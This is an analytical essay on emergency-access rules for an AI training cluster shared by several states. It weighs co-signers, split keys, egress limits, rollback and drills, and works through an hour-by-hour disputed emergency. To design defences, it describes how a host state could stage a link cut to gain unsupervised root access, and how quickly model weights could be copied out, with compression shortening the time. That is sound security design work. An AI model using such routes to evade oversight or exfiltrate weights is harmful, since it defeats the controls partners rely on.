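Under Google's override and the exceptions in cloud contracts, whoever wants access also decides whether there is an emergency. A joint cluster's emergency route must work when nobody can reach the co-signers in other states, because that is when the normal route fails. This conflicts with the requirement that no state can use the emergency route to act alone, even if it declares a false emergency or cuts the link to the others itself.

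Suppose an engineer may act alone once every foreign approver has been silent for an hour. Requests go unanswered whether a storm has broken the cable or a technician has cut it on orders, so the cluster can't distinguish the two. The host state controls the land that the cables cross, so it could interrupt the connection for an hour on any night and blame construction work. In effect, the host state always holds any emergency power that silence unlocks, and the partners should grant such a power only if they could accept that.

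A second outside link makes a staged cut easier to spot. If two links fail independently, each for one hour in 1,000, both will be down for one hour in a million, or about one every 114 years. If both fail in the same minute, they probably share a weak point, such as a trench or a power supply, or somebody cut them on purpose. The simultaneous failure gives the partners evidence for a later dispute, but it won't deter a host that doesn't mind the suspicion.

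Published work addresses parts of this problem but apparently offers no complete design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI through its chips, covers the narrower idea of requiring several jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables chips remotely. It finds that such schemes "have been proposed conceptually but not designed in detail". Rules for emergency access on a joint cluster must therefore be inferred from this partial work and from company practice.

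### Emergency powers sorted by harm

Most emergencies require much less than full access. Stopping the damage and restoring service don't normally involve reading the model's weights. The partners could base the rule for each emergency power on the worst thing a single state could do with it.

| Emergency power | Examples | Who may use it | Worst result if one state abuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Cancel a job, pause the run, block outgoing data | Any one state | The project stands still |
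| Listed repairs | Restart a failed service from its approved copy, reinstall the latest signed roster | Any one state, without changing the listed steps | Short interruptions |
| Protected access | Read weights, change training code, open a root shell, raise the limit on outgoing data | Nobody without a foreign co-signer, emergency or not | None by acting alone, but an unlisted fault may last for days |

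Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a strong version of the stopping power, in which the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres in case the United States tried to take full control of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition, concedes that the United States might not accept this and suggests a milder variant in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. For most emergencies a pause would be better than destruction, because a false alarm would then stop work for hours instead of destroying hardware.

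A state could also stop the run for its own advantage. If state B's national AI project is a few weeks behind the joint run, each day of delay helps B catch up. B might also stop the run to win an argument about money, or to avoid a test that would expose its own tampering. The partners could let a stop lapse after 24 hours unless a second state supports it, and allow each state three days of unsupported stops a quarter. One hostile state could then waste about 3% of the cluster's time, and three states doing the same would waste about 10%. However, B would be unable to stop the run if it discovered a real theft after using up its allowance and couldn't convince another state.

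Blocking outgoing data needs no such limit, because training can continue during the block. But the block must leave the shared log and approval requests open. Otherwise the host could isolate the network, which any state may do, and then justify acting alone because the foreign approvers didn't respond. No single state should be able to use one emergency power to create the conditions for using another.

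A listed repair is a complete instruction that all the partner states have signed in advance. For a damaged roster of approvers, the listed repair would be to reinstall the latest roster that the partners signed. The servers would check those signatures with public keys stored where no update can change them. Each server should also keep a version counter that can only go up, so that it can reject older rosters. Otherwise, state A could reinstall a roster from last spring and restore an approver whom state B had since removed for spying.

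The list could also include restarting the identity service, moving the run to spare hosts, and resuming from the newest checkpoint in the log. Each action would need a daily limit, because a state could otherwise delay the run by repeating it.

No list will cover every fault. Suppose that once every two years an unlisted fault occurs when no foreign co-signer is available, and the cluster loses two days waiting for one. The average loss is one day a year, or about 0.3% of the cluster's time. That seems acceptable for keeping the cross-state rule intact, though the partners will find it harder to accept during an outage.

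Few emergencies, if any, seem to require reading the weights. If a storage system is failing, engineers can copy the encrypted checkpoints to another system without decrypting them. If an intruder has reached a host, any state can isolate that host and leave it running until a foreign co-signer arrives. NIST's caution about two-person rules concerns immediate responses for public and environmental safety, which on a training cluster would nearly always mean stopping something. An unfamiliar fault is the hardest case, because diagnosing it may require a root shell.

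### What a later review can still repair

The value of a later review depends on how much of the harm the project can still repair. Let H be the harm if nobody notices a misuse, R the harm that remains if a reviewer finds it and the project repairs what it can, and p the chance that the reviewer finds it. The expected harm is

pR + (1 − p)H.

Suppose undetected tampering does 100 units of harm (H), tampering that reviewers catch does 5 (R), and reviewers catch 90% of cases (p). The expected harm is then 14.5, so review removes most of it. For copying, R equals H, because finding the theft doesn't bring the copy back. The expected harm stays at 100 even if reviewers catch every case. An improper stop can't be undone either, but the harm is only some idle hours, and a review can discourage the next one.

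With tampering, R grows with every day of training that the project has to discard. A 90-day run loses about 2% of its work if reviewers find the tampering after two days, and 23% if they find it after three weeks.

Copying is a race between the connection and the response. A model of S bytes takes 8S/b seconds to leave over a connection that carries b bits a second. For a model of two terabytes, the times are:

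| Speed of outgoing connection | Time to copy the whole model | Share copied in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All of it, twice |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 23% |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 2.3% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 0.02% |

Egress bandwidth controls, which limit the data that can leave a protected environment, move a cluster down this table. Anthropic introduced them as part of its ASL-3 safeguards and described them as preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. An early benefit was that the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic gave no figures for its limits. It thinks it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

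Thiergart and colleagues point out that their hardware limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of text compression, explains the appeal of such a limit. If only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that, whatever their method. Strict limits can hurt users waiting for a model's answers, but text compresses better than weights, so a defender who compresses the answers can set a lower limit. A cluster used only for training has few such users, so its limit could be very low.

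Thieves can also compress the weights, so the times in the table are not worst cases. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this risk. If a thief could shrink the weights to a quarter of their size, 44 hours would become 11.

For comparison with these times, a rule that OpenAI published in August 2026 sets out a quick response, though it covers AI models' use of tools during training and testing, not staff root sessions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it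 watches.

Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. In that hour, a thief could take two copies of a two-terabyte model at 10 gigabits a second, but only 2.3% of one copy at 100 megabits a second. To keep the loss below 1%, the partners would have to set the limit at about 44 megabits a second. If they relied on a weekly review instead, they would need a limit of about 26 megabits a second to stop one full copy from leaving before the meeting. They would also need to track the total over months, because a thief who takes 1% a week has the whole model in two years.

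### Foreign co-signers inside the building

The most direct way to handle a cut network link is to keep a co-signer from another state on site at all hours. She can approve a root session without a network connection to her capital, and she can inspect the fault herself. Staffing one post takes 168 hours a week. If each officer works an average of 35 hours a week after accounting for leave and training, one post needs five people, and two foreign partners with one post each need ten in total.

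The host can still remove her by expelling her, arresting her or barring her from the work with an order like the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026. It can also deceive her, since she may see only what the host's screens display. Barrett and colleagues warned that approvers must be free to refuse, but they had employees in mind. An officer alone at night in a foreign country, with the host's senior engineer standing at her desk, is under far more pressure than those employees.

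Some of this pressure is manageable. Her own state can supply her signing device and a local copy of the log. The device could accept a duress code, a second PIN that appears to approve a request but locks it. Postings of a few months would give the host less time to recruit her. She also needs written instructions from home on what she may sign while cut off, which should never include copying weights off the cluster.

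### Emergency credentials in several pieces

The partners can split an emergency credential so that using it requires shares from two of three states, instead of relying on a safe on the host's territory. Forethought proposes a similar arrangement for the model weights, which nobody could decrypt unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed, or six of the nine it lists. The proposal sets out no exception for emergencies.

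Requiring every key share is dangerous because losing one blocks access. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul an election in 2025 because decrypting the votes required all three trustees' key shares and one trustee had lost his. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Turner, writing for the news site Digit, reports that the association then decided to require only two of the three shares and to give its trustees clearer written procedures.

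Suppose the trustees are careful and each share is out of reach only 2% of the time, independently of the others. A scheme that needs all three shares still fails about 6% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for one that needs any two of them.

Split credentials have a different weakness on a joint cluster, where the host can seize other parties' shares because they must be kept on site to work when the link is down. The host already has its own share and needs only one more. Each share should therefore be on a device that requires a PIN and erases itself after a few wrong guesses, so that a host that seizes the device and tries to guess the PIN destroys the share. The devices should also sign the request for a specific session instead of rebuilding a key that someone could copy.

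### Notice, delay and the right to object

With a notice period, an engineer announces an emergency action to every partner state and proceeds if nobody objects within, say, four hours. This prevents secret use and gives the others time to ask questions. However, a state can get around it by cutting the link before the notice goes out, so that the others never receive it and cannot object.

The notice period should therefore begin only when another state's machine has returned a signed receipt, so that it cannot start if the link is cut. But it then no longer helps in a real communications failure. It helps only when the link works but no approver responds, for example during a holiday or a political quarrel.

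Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the activity stops if nobody can show that the alert is false, whereas under a notice period an action goes ahead if nobody objects. Treating silence as consent is tolerable for an unlisted repair that involves no protected access, such as replacing a failed cooling controller with an approved spare, but not for a root session, because a receipt from a machine doesn't show that any person agreed.

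A delay could also supplement signatures. Moving checkpoints off a cluster that is about to flood might require all three states' signatures and then a six-hour wait, which would give a government time to learn that someone had coerced its officer and to object. An objection should lapse after a day unless a second state supports it. Otherwise, a state could use objections to stop the project for its own advantage.

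### Limits on what an emergency session can do

Before an emergency root session opens, the machine can erase the weights and keys it holds so that the engineer who logs in cannot copy them. Hardware attestation could then confirm to the foreign co-signer that the machine has restarted with approved software and received no keys. Thiergart and colleagues mention a related idea, that an accelerator may erase its sensitive data when it detects physical tampering.

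Erasure can also destroy the evidence he needs, because some faults exist only in a running machine's memory. Nor does it stop him from hiding a program in the firmware to run when the weights return. So erasing the machine is not a good reason to drop the foreign signature. After the session, the machine should get its keys back only once two states have checked its firmware and software.

Automatic expiry keeps emergency access from becoming permanent. Limiting the length of each grant is not enough, since an engineer could get a dozen two-hour grants in a row. The partners should also limit the total time for each emergency and require a signature from another state for any extension. Expiry has two known weaknesses. It can cut off access in the middle of a long outage, and someone may set the system clock back to delay it.

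Licensed chips could reduce both problems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that act as temporary passwords for a set amount of computation. When a chip has used up its allowance, it shuts down or slows down until it gets a new licence. Because the chip counts operations rather than hours, changing a clock doesn't extend the licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that such licences can work without a network connection and arrive on physical media, but warns that forged licences are a major risk.

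Like the expiring accelerator keys, each licence could require approval from two states. If each licence covered 12 hours of full-speed training, an on-site officer and the host could renew it together during a cable fault. When a licence expires, the chips should also erase the weights, because a stopped chip may still contain them.

Such chips would have to be ordered long in advance, if anyone makes them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which thousands of small circuits across the chip each disable a piece of essential logic when the allowance runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) leaves approval by several independent parties to future work. It also acknowledges that flaws in the circuits could block legitimate use. On a joint cluster, where the design is meant to prevent one state from continuing alone, such flaws could stop all the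 states.

The last safeguard is rollback. After an emergency session that could have affected the run, the project discards all training since the last checkpoint that the states jointly signed before the emergency began. Rollback is stronger than review because it removes any tampering with the model during the emergency, even if nobody detects it. It doesn't undo copying or repair a model that someone altered before that checkpoint. Altered data and software also remain unless the project restores them too.

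Rollback needs a copy of the checkpoint that the host can't destroy, which is another reason to keep an encrypted copy abroad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights to a few sites so that others can monitor how a model is used. Keeping copies in every state would conflict with that advice, but a single foreign copy seems a reasonable compromise. The partners should also restrict who can trigger a rollback, since a state could otherwise slow the project by repeatedly declaring emergencies.

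### A disputed emergency, hour by hour

States A, B and C are training a model in A's territory. B and C each have an officer on site. The three states jointly sign a checkpoint every few hours. The rules described so far apply.

| Time | What happens | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | All three states sign the latest checkpoint | Normal operation |
| 02:00 | The identity service stops issuing logins, but training continues | A may use listed repairs |
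| 02:20 | A's engineer restarts the service from its approved copy and finds its account database damaged | The list has no repair for this |
| 03:00 | He requests a root shell on the identity server | A needs a foreign signature |
| 03:10 | Both outside links go dead before anyone abroad answers | The request passes to the officers on site |
| 03:30 | A declares an emergency and blames roadworks. B's officer refuses to sign because two separate links failed together | Her refusal closes the request until the three states' staff on site have reviewed it |
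| 04:00 | B's officer pauses the run. The cluster saves an encrypted checkpoint and erases the weights from the accelerators | Any state may stop the run for 24 hours |
| 05:00 | C's officer proposes rebuilding the service on a blank server from yesterday's backup | This counts as a new, narrower request |
| 06:00 | B's officer finds the backup's hash in her own copy of the log, and both officers sign | A gets two hours on a machine that has never held weights |
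| 07:30 | The identity service works again | The grant expires at 08:00 |
| 11:00 | One link returns, and B and C compare the missing log entries with their officers' copies | The copies match |
| 12:00 | The states agree to restart from the 01:00 checkpoint | Rollback |

The project has lost three hours of training and spent eight hours idle, about 0.5% of a 90-day run in total. The partners may never learn whether the roadworks story was true, but the outcome doesn't depend on it. Staging the failure would have gained A only a paused cluster and a supervised session on an empty server. If A was honest, it gave up half a day in exchange for its partners' confidence.

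B's decision to pause is open to criticism. Under a strict rollback rule, the pause lost no additional training time, because the project would have discarded the night's training anyway. If the partners had agreed to keep the night's work after checking it, the pause would have wasted up to eight hours, and A could fairly ask whether B had wanted the delay.

If the override had opened after an hour of silence, A would have had unsupervised root access from 04:10 until 11:00, nearly seven hours. Even with the links down, A's staff could have copied the weights to a drive inside the building, and at 10 gigabits a second they would have had time for 15 copies.

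A could also have ordered its police to remove both officers at 03:30. Nobody on site could then have signed or paused the run for B or C. Training would have continued on approved code until the licence ran out, at most 12 hours later. Until then, only the chips' resistance to physical attack would have kept the weights from A. The partners would at least have known that A had broken the agreement, which they could not have known if only a cable had been cut.

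### Drills and signs of drift

The partners need to practise with the link cut, because the on-site officers are then on their own. If a post has five officers and only the one on duty takes part, quarterly drills give each officer a turn about every 15 months, which is too rare. Monthly drills would give each a turn about every five months. Some drills should take place at night and without warning the staff on duty. Each drill should record how long it takes to get a foreign signature, whether the split credential works, and how many of the simulated faults the repair list covers.

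An attacker could also use a drill as cover, because everyone expects odd behaviour during one. Drill credentials should therefore give access only to machines with dummy data. NIST's catalogue calls for tests of whether data can escape, and the partners could run one by trying to send out a two-terabyte dummy file. At least once a year, they should also restore the foreign copy of a checkpoint and confirm that it runs.

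Emergency access can gradually become routine, which is harder to notice than a failed drill, but monthly figures on its use would help. The thresholds in the table are suggestions.

| Measure | Sign of drift |
|---|---|
| Emergency uses, by state and cause | The same cause appears three times and nobody has built a normal tool for it |
| Share of privileged actions that took the emergency route | It rises for two quarters in a row |
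| Length of emergency sessions | Most run until they expire |
| Uses that a reviewer from another state examined within a day | Fewer than 95% |
| Hours lost to single-state stops | One state accounts for most of them and rarely wins support |
| Improper test requests that on-site officers approved | Any increase, especially at night |
| Open exceptions to the rules, and their age | Old exceptions remain open |

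Exceptions accumulate within single companies too. When Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards, it said it planned to resolve and reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and to track more visibly whether it resolved them on time. It did not report how many there were.

A gradual increase in emergency use is hard to detect from monthly counts because the numbers are small. If a cluster normally has two emergency uses a month, an alarm set at six would go off by chance in about one month in 60. But if the true rate rose to three a month, the alarm would still go off in only about one month in 12. Yearly totals make the increase easier to detect, because a cluster that averages 24 uses a year would reach 36 by chance in only about one year in 75.

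A real increase may still have an innocent cause, such as ageing hardware, so the partners should look into the causes before they blame anyone. They should also check the count against the scheduler's records, since staff who know they are judged by it have a reason to leave some uses out.
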